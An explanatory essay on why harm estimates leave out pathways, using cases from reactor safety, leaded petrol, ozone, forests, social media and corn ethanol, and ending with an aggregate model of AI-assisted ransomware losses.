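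The accident at Three Mile Island fits the study's estimates for accidents and releases of that size better than its estimate for core melts. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected in the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (WASH-1400 was the study's report number) found the study's probability for a release of this size consistent with what had happened. The study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years implies a 2% chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years, and the top of its range implies a 10% chance. A single accident can't refute either figure, but it fits the reviewers' opinion that a factor of 5 was too small a margin of uncertainty.

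The radioactive release at Three Mile Island did very little harm. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident* called the expected health effects immeasurably small. But the President's Commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, and more if it could not. An estimate that counted only deaths would have shown almost no harm.

### What people do with the missing branches

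Someone checking the ozone forecasts in 1980 could have questioned every reaction rate without discovering the role of polar clouds. The gap in the reactor study was easier to see. Its critics named fires, earthquakes, common-cause failures and confused operators. That makes it harder to understand why readers put so much trust in the study's total risk estimate.

A psychological experiment offers part of an answer. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the six branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing share into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the results:

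| Who saw the tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | — |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | — |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share in the first version and 28% in the second. They spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% only because other causes were missing from the page. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, but the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the difference may be due to chance. In a second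 study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

The "correct" shares come from the people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns, so the experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy. People may also have had sensible reasons for their answers. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: causes that aren't on the page may be harder to think of (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), and they may assume that the tree includes everything important (credibility). Trusting the diagram is reasonable if its author was thorough, but readers can't check that from the diagram itself.

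The experiment tested people reading a finished fault tree, so it does not explain why Rasmussen's team left things out. But it suggests that the figure for "everything else" in a risk estimate will usually be too low, even when an expert supplies it.

### Reactor studies since 1979

Three Mile Island restored much of the Reactor Safety Study's reputation, because the study's method had pointed to the kind of accident that happened. Engineers kept the method and applied it to more possible causes of accidents. The President's Commission had found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected huge amounts of operating data but had no systematic way to look for danger signals. In 1979 the NRC began screening plants' reports for near-accidents like the one at Davis-Besse and calculating how close each had come to damaging a core. A new study of five plants followed, and in 1989 the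 NRC set up a formal committee to review the draft, since poor peer review had been one of the main complaints about the Reactor Safety Study in 1978. In 1991 the NRC asked the operators of every plant to look for weaknesses to fires and earthquakes. At some plants the estimated risk from fire was as large as the risk from all failures that start with the plant's own equipment.

Some gaps have lasted much longer. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of the industry's safety record, complained that later plant studies assumed ageing did no damage, assumed reactor vessels could not fail, and used lower rates of worker error than experience supported. Analysts have since developed ways to estimate how often a crew will take a harmful action, but many plant studies still leave such actions out. The regulator still relies on safety margins and several independent barriers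 to cover what the studies omit.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out power to several reactors at once, and three of them melted down. Geologists had warned of large tsunamis on that coast, but most risk studies, in Japan and elsewhere, analysed one reactor at a time, as if the neighbouring reactors were unharmed and could supply power and staff.

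## What makes a pathway likely to be left out?

The steps missing from the five cases have little in common physically. They involve arteries, forest edges, teenagers' friendships, polar clouds and the crew of a control room. But some shared features may explain why analysts overlooked them or chose not to count them. Analysts seem more likely to leave out a pathway if:

- the harm takes years or decades to appear
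- it falls thinly on a large number of people
- it falls on people who do not use the technology
- it passes through people's behaviour or through institutions
- nobody already collects data on it
- it has no accepted price
- understanding it takes two disciplines at once
- whoever pays for the estimate gains from a narrow boundary

### Why these features matter

A small increase in each person's risk can cause enormous harm in total and still be hard to detect. Suppose 1% of people die of a common disease each year. If a product doubles that risk for a million workers, 10,000 more of them die each year. Researchers would need to compare about 2,300 exposed people with 2,300 unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the product instead raises the risk from 1% to 1.1% for 300 million people, 300,000 more die each year, but researchers would need about 163,000 people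 in each group for the same chance. Detection is even harder when the disease appears long after exposure, because people move, change jobs and take up other habits in the meantime.

Harm to non-users, a kind of spillover, escapes the usual checks. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024) that buyers may ignore such effects, that lawsuits typically require evidence of harm, and that lawmakers often wait for it too. A company's customer records also won't include the people its product hurts indirectly. Behaviour is difficult to estimate because it changes with experience. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and get a stable failure rate, but a crew that misreads its instruments once will learn from the mistake, and so may other crews.

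Analysts also tend to count what they already have numbers for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from language models. Hostile statements about a group are easy to spot, so developers can train models not to make them, but the models still associate groups with stereotypes in subtler ways that are harder to measure. Harms without a price are similarly easy to leave out when the total is in money. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed a rule on power plants that kill fish by drawing in river water, it left out 98% of the fish populations it had tried to count, presumably because most of those fish have no market value.

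The European Environment Agency reached some of the same conclusions from different cases. Its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) repeats twelve lessons that the agency drew in 2001 from 14 histories of hazards. They include monitoring health and the environment over the long term, removing obstacles between disciplines, and keeping regulators independent of interested parties. The agency chose mostly cases in which governments had acted too late, so its lessons support the list but don't show how often these features lead to an omission.

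### Testing the features on the cases

A feature can explain an omission only if the missing pathway has it and the pathway analysts counted does not. For example, carbon dioxide from cleared and logged forests reaches people through the same air, so harm to non-users can't explain why the ordinary count included clearing but not logging. The table applies this test and lists lead twice because the early investigators and the 2019 Global Burden of Disease study left out different things.

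| Feature | Lead, 1925–1965: slow poisoning of the public | Lead, 2019: damaged arteries | Forest: logging, edges, forgone absorption | Social media: effects of other people's use | Ozone: reactions on polar clouds | Reactors: crews that turn down safety systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Thinly spread | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown | No | No |
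| Harms non-users | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Behaviour or institutions | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| No data series | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No accepted price | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Two disciplines | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor gains | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The reactor study gets a "partly" for its sponsor because the Atomic Energy Commission, which began it, also had the job of promoting nuclear power.

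Early leaded petrol has six of the eight features, the most of any case. The most common features are the need for two disciplines and the lack of data, each clearly present in four cases. In the ozone case, nobody had combined the laboratory chemistry with the satellite team's work on polar clouds.

In other respects, the ozone hole does not fit this pattern. It appeared faster than the loss the models predicted, it was concentrated over one continent, and instruments on the ground and in orbit recorded it. Casper and colleagues include ozone among the debates in which industries spread doubt about a risk, but that doesn't explain why the chemists' models missed the hole. The pathway the chemists did count, from spray cans to skin cancer, was slow and thinly spread, and it harmed people who had never bought a spray can. These three features therefore make a pathway more likely to be left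 out but don't guarantee it.

None of the cases supports the feature about price, because most of the estimates were in deaths, tonnes of carbon, ozone or symptoms. That feature matters mainly for analyses that compare costs and benefits in money. The artery damage missing from the 2019 lead estimate has none of the eight features. It was as slow, thinly spread and well recorded as the blood pressure effect that the researchers counted, but they left it out because they thought the evidence for it was weaker.

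### Harms that feed themselves

A feedback is especially easy to underestimate, because an analyst who counts the direct effect and its first consequences can still miss most of the total. Suppose a harm of size 1 returns as new cause and produces a further harm of size f, which produces f × f, and so on. If f is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the rounds add up to a finite total:

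total = direct effect × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = direct effect / (1 − f)

If every 10 hectares of forest that burn dry out their surroundings enough for another 6 to burn, f is 0.6 and a 10-hectare fire eventually destroys 25 hectares. An f of 0.3 multiplies the direct effect by about 1.4, an f of 0.6 by 2.5, and an f of 0.8 by 5. The later rounds take time. If each takes a decade and f is 0.8, an estimate that stops after 20 years includes only 2.44 times the direct effect, rather than the eventual 5 times.

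When several loops act on the same harm, their combined multiple depends on the sum of their f values. One loop with an f of 0.4 multiplies the direct effect by 1.7. Two such loops have a combined f of 0.8 and multiply it by 5, so an analyst who knows about only one of them gets a third of the true total. A loop that weakens its own cause has a negative f. If f is −0.5, the total is two thirds of the direct effect, so leaving the loop out makes the estimate too high.

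Under the formula, a modest uncertainty about f also produces a lopsided uncertainty about the total. Suppose researchers estimate f at 0.6 and are fairly sure it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The total is then 2.5 times the direct effect, with a range from 1.7 to 5, so the upper end is three times as far from the central estimate as the lower end.

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) explains why forecasts of global warming had a long upper tail. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warming causes other changes, such as the loss of ice that reflects sunlight, and these add to the warming. The usual estimates of 2 to 4.5 °C imply that f, the share of total warming that comes from these changes, is between 0.41 and 0.73. The paper shows that a small uncertainty in f produces an uncertainty in the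 ratio of total warming to the initial 1.2 °C that is larger by roughly the square of that ratio. When the ratio is 3, the uncertainty grows ninefold.

Measuring f more precisely therefore helps less than one might expect. With an average f of 0.65, halving the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 in the formula cuts the chance of more than 8 °C of warming from about 16% to 2%, but the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C stays at about 18%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did narrow its likely range to 2.5–4 °C in 2021, partly by using evidence from past climates, which reflects the combined effect of the loops.

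The formula has no answer when f is exactly 1, and above 1 it gives a negative total, which makes no sense. It also assumes that the same share returns however large the harm becomes. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argued that this assumption creates the long tail. Roe and Baker had dropped a term that grows with the square of the temperature change. That term is negligible for small changes, but the range in which analysts can safely ignore it shrinks to nothing as f approaches 1. With the term restored, the total stays finite even at f = 1. The table compares the simple formula with an invented loop in which the returning share falls by 0.05 for every unit of total harm:

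| f | Total, simple formula | Total, weakening loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 | No finite total | 4.5 |

Zaliapin and Ghil leave open the possibility of large surprises. In their simple climate model, a small push can cause a large change near a tipping point, where one stable climate gives way to another.

Many real loops must weaken eventually, since a burning forest runs out of trees and teenagers have only so much social life to move online. Nobody has measured f for these two loops, so the formula can't give the missing figure for either. A claim that feedback multiplies a harm by five needs evidence that f is close to 0.8 and stays there as the harm grows.

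### Entering the unproved as zero

Many estimates, including the 2019 lead estimate, count only the pathways that researchers consider well established. An unproved pathway therefore adds nothing to the total, just as if researchers had shown it to be harmless.

"No evidence of harm" can mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Even a good safety record may prove little. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. If the risk of disaster had been 28% per flight, there would still have been a 5% chance of nine safe flights in a row, so the record could rule out only higher risks.

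Agencies often omit effects they consider important because they lack the data to quantify them. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 cost-benefit analyses that the EPA prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, the agency lacked the data to quantify benefits it had described as important, significant or substantial, or potentially so, and left them out of the total. Its analysis of arsenic in drinking water omitted five of the seven kinds of cancer associated with arsenic. For mercury from power plants, it put a money value only on the IQ points lost by children whose mothers had eaten fish from recreational fishing in US waters while pregnant, which left out the effects of all fish sold commercially.

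Costs can be missing too, but they are usually easier to quantify, since a company knows what it pays for a smokestack filter. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whose study Sinden cites, found that only two of 106 analyses by US agencies fully quantified both costs and benefits. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), 11 of 30 major US rules in the 2023 fiscal year lacked a figure for costs, benefits or both.

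In January 2026 the EPA went further and stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". Scientific panels had reviewed the evidence on particles for decades, unlike the blood pressure studies that the agency set aside in 1985. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the agency had long published ranges as well as single figures. The new analysis also devotes only six lines to uncertainty about costs, which the agency still counts. Another commentator, in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), suspected that past practice had exaggerated the benefits but did not think removing them altogether was a solution.

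A serious argument for requiring proof is that anyone can think of ways a technology might hurt people, and an estimate that included them all would make almost any technology look unacceptable. Suppose critics suggest 20 ways a product might kill 1,000 people a year, and each has a 5% chance of being real. Counting all 20 in full gives 20,000 deaths a year, counting none gives zero, and the expected number is 1,000. But if each chance is really 0.5%, the expected number is 100, and often nobody can show which chance is right. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who make this objection to estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

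Speculation also has drawbacks. Masur and Posner warn that agencies sometimes justify rules with unquantified benefits without knowing whether those benefits exceed the costs. Andrews, who would like society to anticipate more harms, accepts that society wastes less money on insignificant concerns when it waits for evidence. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski write in the World Happiness Report that policies built on overstated evidence may fail or do unintended harm.

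This defence supports a high standard of proof for announcing that a harm exists, and for expensive rules that would be hard to reverse. It doesn't justify counting the harm as zero in the total, because an analyst can write "not estimated" or give a range that includes zero, as the 2021 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study did for lead. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that requiring companies to disclose what they know about a product needs less proof of harm than restricting the product, and helps to produce the missing evidence.

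### Research that is slower than the technology

Requiring proof of harm does more damage when a technology changes faster than anyone can study it. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that this is now normal for digital products. They begin with a London inquest that found online content had contributed to a 14-year-old girl's death in 2017, while scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies harm people.

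According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, she and Matias see a cycle in which companies release products quickly and spend too little on safety research. The work falls to university scientists who lack money and access to the companies' data, so good evidence about causes arrives late. Governments then have weak grounds for regulation, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Orben and Matias say some executives have allegedly refused to invest heavily in safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

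TikTok shows how much faster an app can spread than research on its effects. It launched in Britain in 2018 and had 17.7 million monthly users there two years later, about a quarter of the population, as Orben notes in Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*. She adds that funders usually pay for research only once public concern is high, and that it then takes years to follow people for long enough to show a cause, by which time the app has changed.

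Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies. Panels of experts or affected people would set that standard, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Researchers would test remedies while still studying the harm, since a remedy that works is also evidence about the cause. The public would report harms to a registry, much as people report polluted rivers.

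A registry suits harms that victims can recognise, such as sextortion. It would have captured little of the harm from lead, because nobody who has a heart attack can tell that lead contributed to it. Testing remedies on individuals would also miss effects on other people.

Others have largely welcomed the proposal. In *Bad If True*, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports supports a public list of possible harms that would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. It says that people accuse it of lacking rigour when it moves fast, but that harm accumulates while it waits for scientists to agree. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025), which Orben co-authored, also questions whether proof of a cause must come before any intervention.

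In a report commissioned by the UK government, 14 academics, including Orben and Przybylski, accept that harm may accumulate while governments wait for better evidence. But they give more weight to the risk that blaming social media for young people's worsening mental health could distract from social and economic causes and lead to policies that don't work or that restrict people's rights. They found no experiment in which healthy adolescents cut down on social media to see whether their mental health improved, although the platforms had been popular for more than a decade. That supports the complaint about slow research, but it also means that governments using a lower standard of proof would have had little experimental evidence to go on. Mansfield and colleagues, writing a month before Orben and Matias, put more emphasis on correcting the weaknesses of existing studies than on speed.

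The standard of evidence can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In 2019 the World Health Organization advised parents to limit screen time for children under five, although it acknowledged that the evidence was poor. It had found no harm from cutting down, so families would lose little if the advice was wrong. A mistaken social media ban for teenagers would do more harm, because many of them use social media to keep in touch with friends.

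Governments could instead slow the technology down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses an economic model to study how fast a regulator should let a possibly harmful technology grow. Slow growth gives society time to learn whether the harm is real and to develop remedies, which the model assumes are harder to find once the technology is in wide use. But the extra time helps only if somebody independent uses it for research, which did not happen in the first decades of leaded petrol.

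## Do first estimates usually turn out too low?

Leaded petrol and the ozone hole became famous because they turned out worse than most experts had expected. Historians pay less attention to predicted harms that matched their first estimate or never happened, so famous cases can't show how often first estimates are too low.

Suppose experts estimate the harm of 100 new technologies, and their estimates are far too low for 10 of them and far too high for another 10. A historian of ignored warnings will write about the first 10, because people died while governments waited. The historian would write the same book if the estimates had been far too high for 40 technologies instead of 10, so the book can't show whether estimates are more often too low or too high.

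The European Environment Agency has acknowledged this gap in its own work. The 14 histories in its 2001 volume were all false negatives, cases in which nobody acted on early warnings. While preparing the volume, the editors asked industry representatives for false positives, cases in which governments took precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Groups sceptical of health alarms make the opposite selection. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* covers only alarms it describes as exaggerated or baseless, and someone who read nothing else might conclude that first estimates are nearly always too high.

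### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the agency's 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to count the false positives. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. At least 27 of these came from the American Council's list. To qualify as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had acted on a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The chapter gives a verdict on every case, and the verdicts add up as follows:

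| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives.

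Their criteria make false positives hard to find. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false positives could rise from 4 to 36. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the criteria in the journal article that first reported the count could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat writes in *Start Worrying* that after 30 years of study, scientists generally accept that everyday electromagnetic fields are not a hazard. The 2013 chapter still lists them as undecided.

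*The perils of precaution*, by the advocacy group Scientific Alliance, also objects to leaving out alarms on which no regulator acted. One such alarm linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. Large studies found no link, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated while the alarm lasted. Excluding this case makes sense in a study of regulation, but less sense when asking how often first estimates of harm are too high.

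Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suspect that some of the 88 allegations came from companies that claim over-regulation as a strategy, which would make the list a poor sample of what regulators do.

The sociologist Allan Mazur worked from a less biased list. He revisited 31 public controversies over technology, dating from 1948 to 1971, that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 account. The list was less biased because Lawless had chosen the cases for being controversial, decades before anyone could give a final verdict on many of them. According to a review in Resources of Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised institution were right more often than those from a government agent or a campaign group.

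About four in ten of these warnings were therefore mistaken, far more than Hansen and Tickner's 4 in 88. But Mazur judged only whether a threat was real, not whether its first estimate was the right size. Lawless's list also could not include harms that caused no public controversy, such as lead's damage to arteries.

### Saccharin

Rats that ate the artificial sweetener saccharin developed bladder cancer, and in 1977 the United States required a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later worked out how saccharin causes cancer in rats and concluded that the mechanism appears to be irrelevant to people. Anyone who had multiplied the rats' risk by the number of people using saccharin would have predicted a large harm from a pathway that appears not to exist in humans. Hansen and Tickner think the warning was still justified, because nobody in 1977 could have known that the effect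 was specific to rats.

Regulators often make cautious assumptions of this kind so that any error is on the safe side. The Mercatus Center, a US think tank that is often critical of regulation, argues that such choices are policy decisions hidden inside scientific assessments and that they distort estimates of what a rule will achieve. An estimate can therefore be too high for the pathways it includes and still leave others out. Analysts can't tell whether the total is too high or too low unless they know the size of both errors.

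### Corn ethanol and cleared land

Saccharin was thought to cause harm directly, but estimates of indirect harm can shrink too. The estimated effect of lead on crime fell after researchers corrected for publication bias, and researchers still dispute whether group effects make social media more harmful than trials suggest. Among such disputes, the one over ethanol, a petrol substitute that American producers make mainly from corn, has the longest record of numerical estimates.

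Before 2008, most analysts thought that replacing petrol with corn ethanol would modestly reduce greenhouse gas emissions. One widely used model, GREET, put petrol's emissions at 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy and ethanol's at 74, a saving of 20%. Ethanol's figure was lower only because the model subtracted 62 grams for the carbon dioxide that the corn absorbed as it grew.

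Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, called this one-sided, because the analysts counted the carbon benefit of using land for fuel but not the carbon cost of taking it away from food. Many had mentioned that cost and then left it out because it was difficult to quantify. The paper used a model of world agriculture to trace what would happen if the United States made an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year:

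1. The ethanol would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland. A by-product of ethanol replaces about a third of the lost animal feed.
2. Corn prices would rise by 40%, and American corn exports would be 62% lower than otherwise.
3. Farmers in the United States and abroad would clear forest and grassland to grow the missing grain. Lower yields abroad mean that they would need more land per tonne, so the total would come to 10.8 million hectares.
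4. Each cleared hectare would release an average of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 3.8 billion tonnes in all.

Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, the clearing adds 104 g/MJ and raises ethanol's total to 177 g/MJ, 93% more than petrol. Without the clearing, ethanol saves about 18 g a year compared with petrol for each megajoule of annual production, so it would take roughly 170 years to offset the 30 × 104 grams from clearing. The paper's figure is 167 years.

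These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Spreading the emissions from clearing land over 100 years instead of 30 reduces them to 31 g/MJ, which makes ethanol 14% worse than petrol instead of 93% worse. Searchinger and colleagues also assumed that higher prices would not raise yields overall, because lower yields on poorer land would cancel out any gains. In a milder scenario, with higher yields, less carbon lost per hectare and more efficient ethanol production, the payback time fell to 34 years. Dumortier and colleagues reran a modified version of the same farm model and got payback times from 31 to 180 years.

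Regulators accepted the new pathway but gave it a much smaller value. California's proposed figure in 2009 was 30 g/MJ, according to a letter of objection from an ethanol trade group, the Renewable Fuels Association (2009). Most of the later figures appear in Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*:

| Estimate for corn ethanol | Emissions from land-use change (g/MJ) |
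|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 |
| California, 2009 | 30 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2010 | 26 |
| California, value in use in 2019 | 20 |
| GREET model, 2020 | 7 |
| Lark and colleagues, 2022 (US land only) | 39 |

The EPA's figure mattered most because US law requires corn ethanol to produce at least 20% less greenhouse gas than petrol, and the agency estimated 21.4% less. Land-use change made up more than a third of ethanol's emissions in that estimate, so even at a quarter of the size first estimated, land-use emissions nearly disqualified the fuel.

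Malins, Plevin and Edwards (2020), in *How robust are reductions in modeled estimates from GTAP-BIO*, questioned the falling estimates from GTAP-BIO, a trade model that researchers often use to make such estimates. Other researchers defended the model in a published *Response*.

Lark and colleagues then re-examined the question using data on what farmers had done. The EPA had expected land-use change inside the United States to reduce emissions by 3.8 g/MJ. Lark and colleagues compared land use between 2008 and 2016 with an estimate of what would have happened if the government had not expanded its ethanol mandate in 2007. They found that the expansion added 2.1 million hectares of cropland, and that this land and heavier fertiliser use emitted 38.7 g/MJ. Using this figure in the EPA's calculation raises ethanol's total from 73 to 116 g/MJ, 24% above petrol. With California's calculation,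 ethanol's emissions are 12.5% above petrol's, and with the GREET model's, they are 3% below. Any clearing abroad that these calculations miss would add to ethanol's emissions.

The US Department of Agriculture rejected the result in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Much of the extra cropland had been in a programme that pays farmers to grow grass instead of crops, usually for 10 to 15 years. The department calculated that the grass would have had to store 4.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre every year for 15 years to release as much as Lark and colleagues estimated. Its own model assumes about 0.4 tonnes. The department conceded that some of the land had been out of cultivation for longer, but even 30 years of storage would require 2.4 tonnes an acre each year. It also cited a finding that the study had counted some fertiliser emissions twice,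 and objected that demand for ethanol had grown for reasons other than the mandate.

If the department is right about both the soil and the fertiliser, the study's carbon losses are cut to a tenth and its fertiliser emissions are removed, which brings the EPA's total to about 80 g/MJ. Ethanol would then emit 14% less than petrol, still short of the legal target of 20%.

In 2025 the EPA told Congress that the mandate had had a "modest negative effect on the environment", according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA Publishes Third RFS Impact Report* (2025). The Department of Agriculture also disagreed with this assessment. In December 2025 the trade group Growth Energy (2025) was still pressing California to lower its figure, and the EPA has since set new fuel standards for 2026 and 2027. Searchinger and colleagues were right to add land clearing to the calculation, since a value of zero was plainly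 wrong. Their estimate was probably several times too high, but later figures vary so widely that ethanol could be either better or worse than petrol.

### What rules cost

Before regulators restrict a technology, they also estimate what companies will spend to comply. These estimates are often too high. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared advance estimates with later ones for 28 rules. The advance estimate of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for three.

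Regulations can cost less than forecast because companies find cheaper ways to comply. This seems to matter most for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. For those rules, regulators consistently overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed. For the other environmental and workplace rules, the estimated cost per unit was too low about as often as it was too high. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules removed less pollution than regulators had expected, which suggests that the forecasts of their benefits were also too high.

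### Side effects in both directions

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that efforts to reduce one risk often create or increase another, which they called a countervailing risk. Producers cure bacon and ham with nitrites, for example, partly because nitrites stop the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can also form cancer-causing compounds in the body. An estimate of the net harm from nitrites that included the cancers but not the prevented botulism would be too high.

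Because nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, US regulators decided not to ban them. In 1978 they told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction that forms cancer-causing compounds. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of these compounds. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level without any loss of protection against botulism. A forecast that assumed that less nitrite would mean more botulism would have overestimated the danger of the rule, because it ignored the changes producers could make.

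In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz replied to Graham and Wiener's approach, arguing that analysts who search for a rule's harmful side effects should search equally hard for its beneficial ones, because looking only for the harmful ones biases the result against regulation. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, but the phase-out also had a very large beneficial side effect for the climate, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) put the climate benefit at 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over two decades, worth about €2.15 trillion at €10 a tonne.

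If removing a technology has a beneficial side effect, the technology was causing a harm. Rascoff and Revesz were therefore in effect describing missing harms, while Graham and Wiener were describing missing benefits. Both are easy to overlook for the same reasons that indirect harms are. People saved from botulism by nitrites never knew it, just as people with heart disease can't tell when lead contributed to it. Adaptation is hard to include because it depends on people's behaviour and often on inventions that do not yet exist. Companies have an incentive to publicise their products' benefits, so analysts may overlook benefits to buyers less often than harms to everyone else. That incentive is weaker for benefits to people who never buy the product.

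Readers can safely assume that a new estimate of harm is incomplete, since Sinden found that even the EPA's analyses of major rules usually left out potentially important benefits. But an incomplete estimate may be too high or too low. To show that it is too low, someone has to identify the missing harm, estimate its size and look just as hard for missing benefits. Lead's damage to arteries meets this standard, because lead does nothing useful in the body that could offset it. For corn ethanol, 18 years of research have not settled whether the total is higher or lower than petrol's.

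## What do present estimates of AI harm count?

Researchers can at least argue about a single total for corn ethanol. Nobody has an accepted total for the harm that AI does now or might do later. Researchers instead estimate particular harms, mostly in four ways:

| Kind of estimate | Endpoint | Boundary | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of misuse | Usually expected losses in dollars a year | Chosen types of attack by people using AI | Crime statistics, AI test scores, expert judgement |
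| Uplift trial | Whether people complete a task | The tasks, people and AI models in the trial | Direct measurement |
| Incident count | Number of reported events | Events that somebody noticed and linked to AI | News, company and official reports |
| Expert survey | Probability of an event, or expected damage | The event, period and conditions in the question | Judgement |

### A model of ransomware

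Uplift is the extra ability that access to an AI system gives someone, usually someone attempting harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated it for nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, as part of a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. For each type, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first did this for a baseline in which AI gives attackers little or no help, then estimated how AI would change each factor.

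Their most detailed example is ransomware attacks on small companies, in which a gang copies a company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. The baseline estimate is:

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

That means 128 successful attacks a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of getting through each step. For example, a gang that has already broken in has a 65% chance of spreading through the network, a 90% chance of collecting the data and an 80% chance of encrypting the files. Each successful attack causes about $650,000 in costs to get the company running again and an average of $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. An estimate that counted only ransoms would come to about $21 million a year.

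The data behind these factors are poor because attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose attacks. A year earlier, the survey that supplied the recovery cost reported $1.5 million for companies of about this size, and using that figure would double the total.

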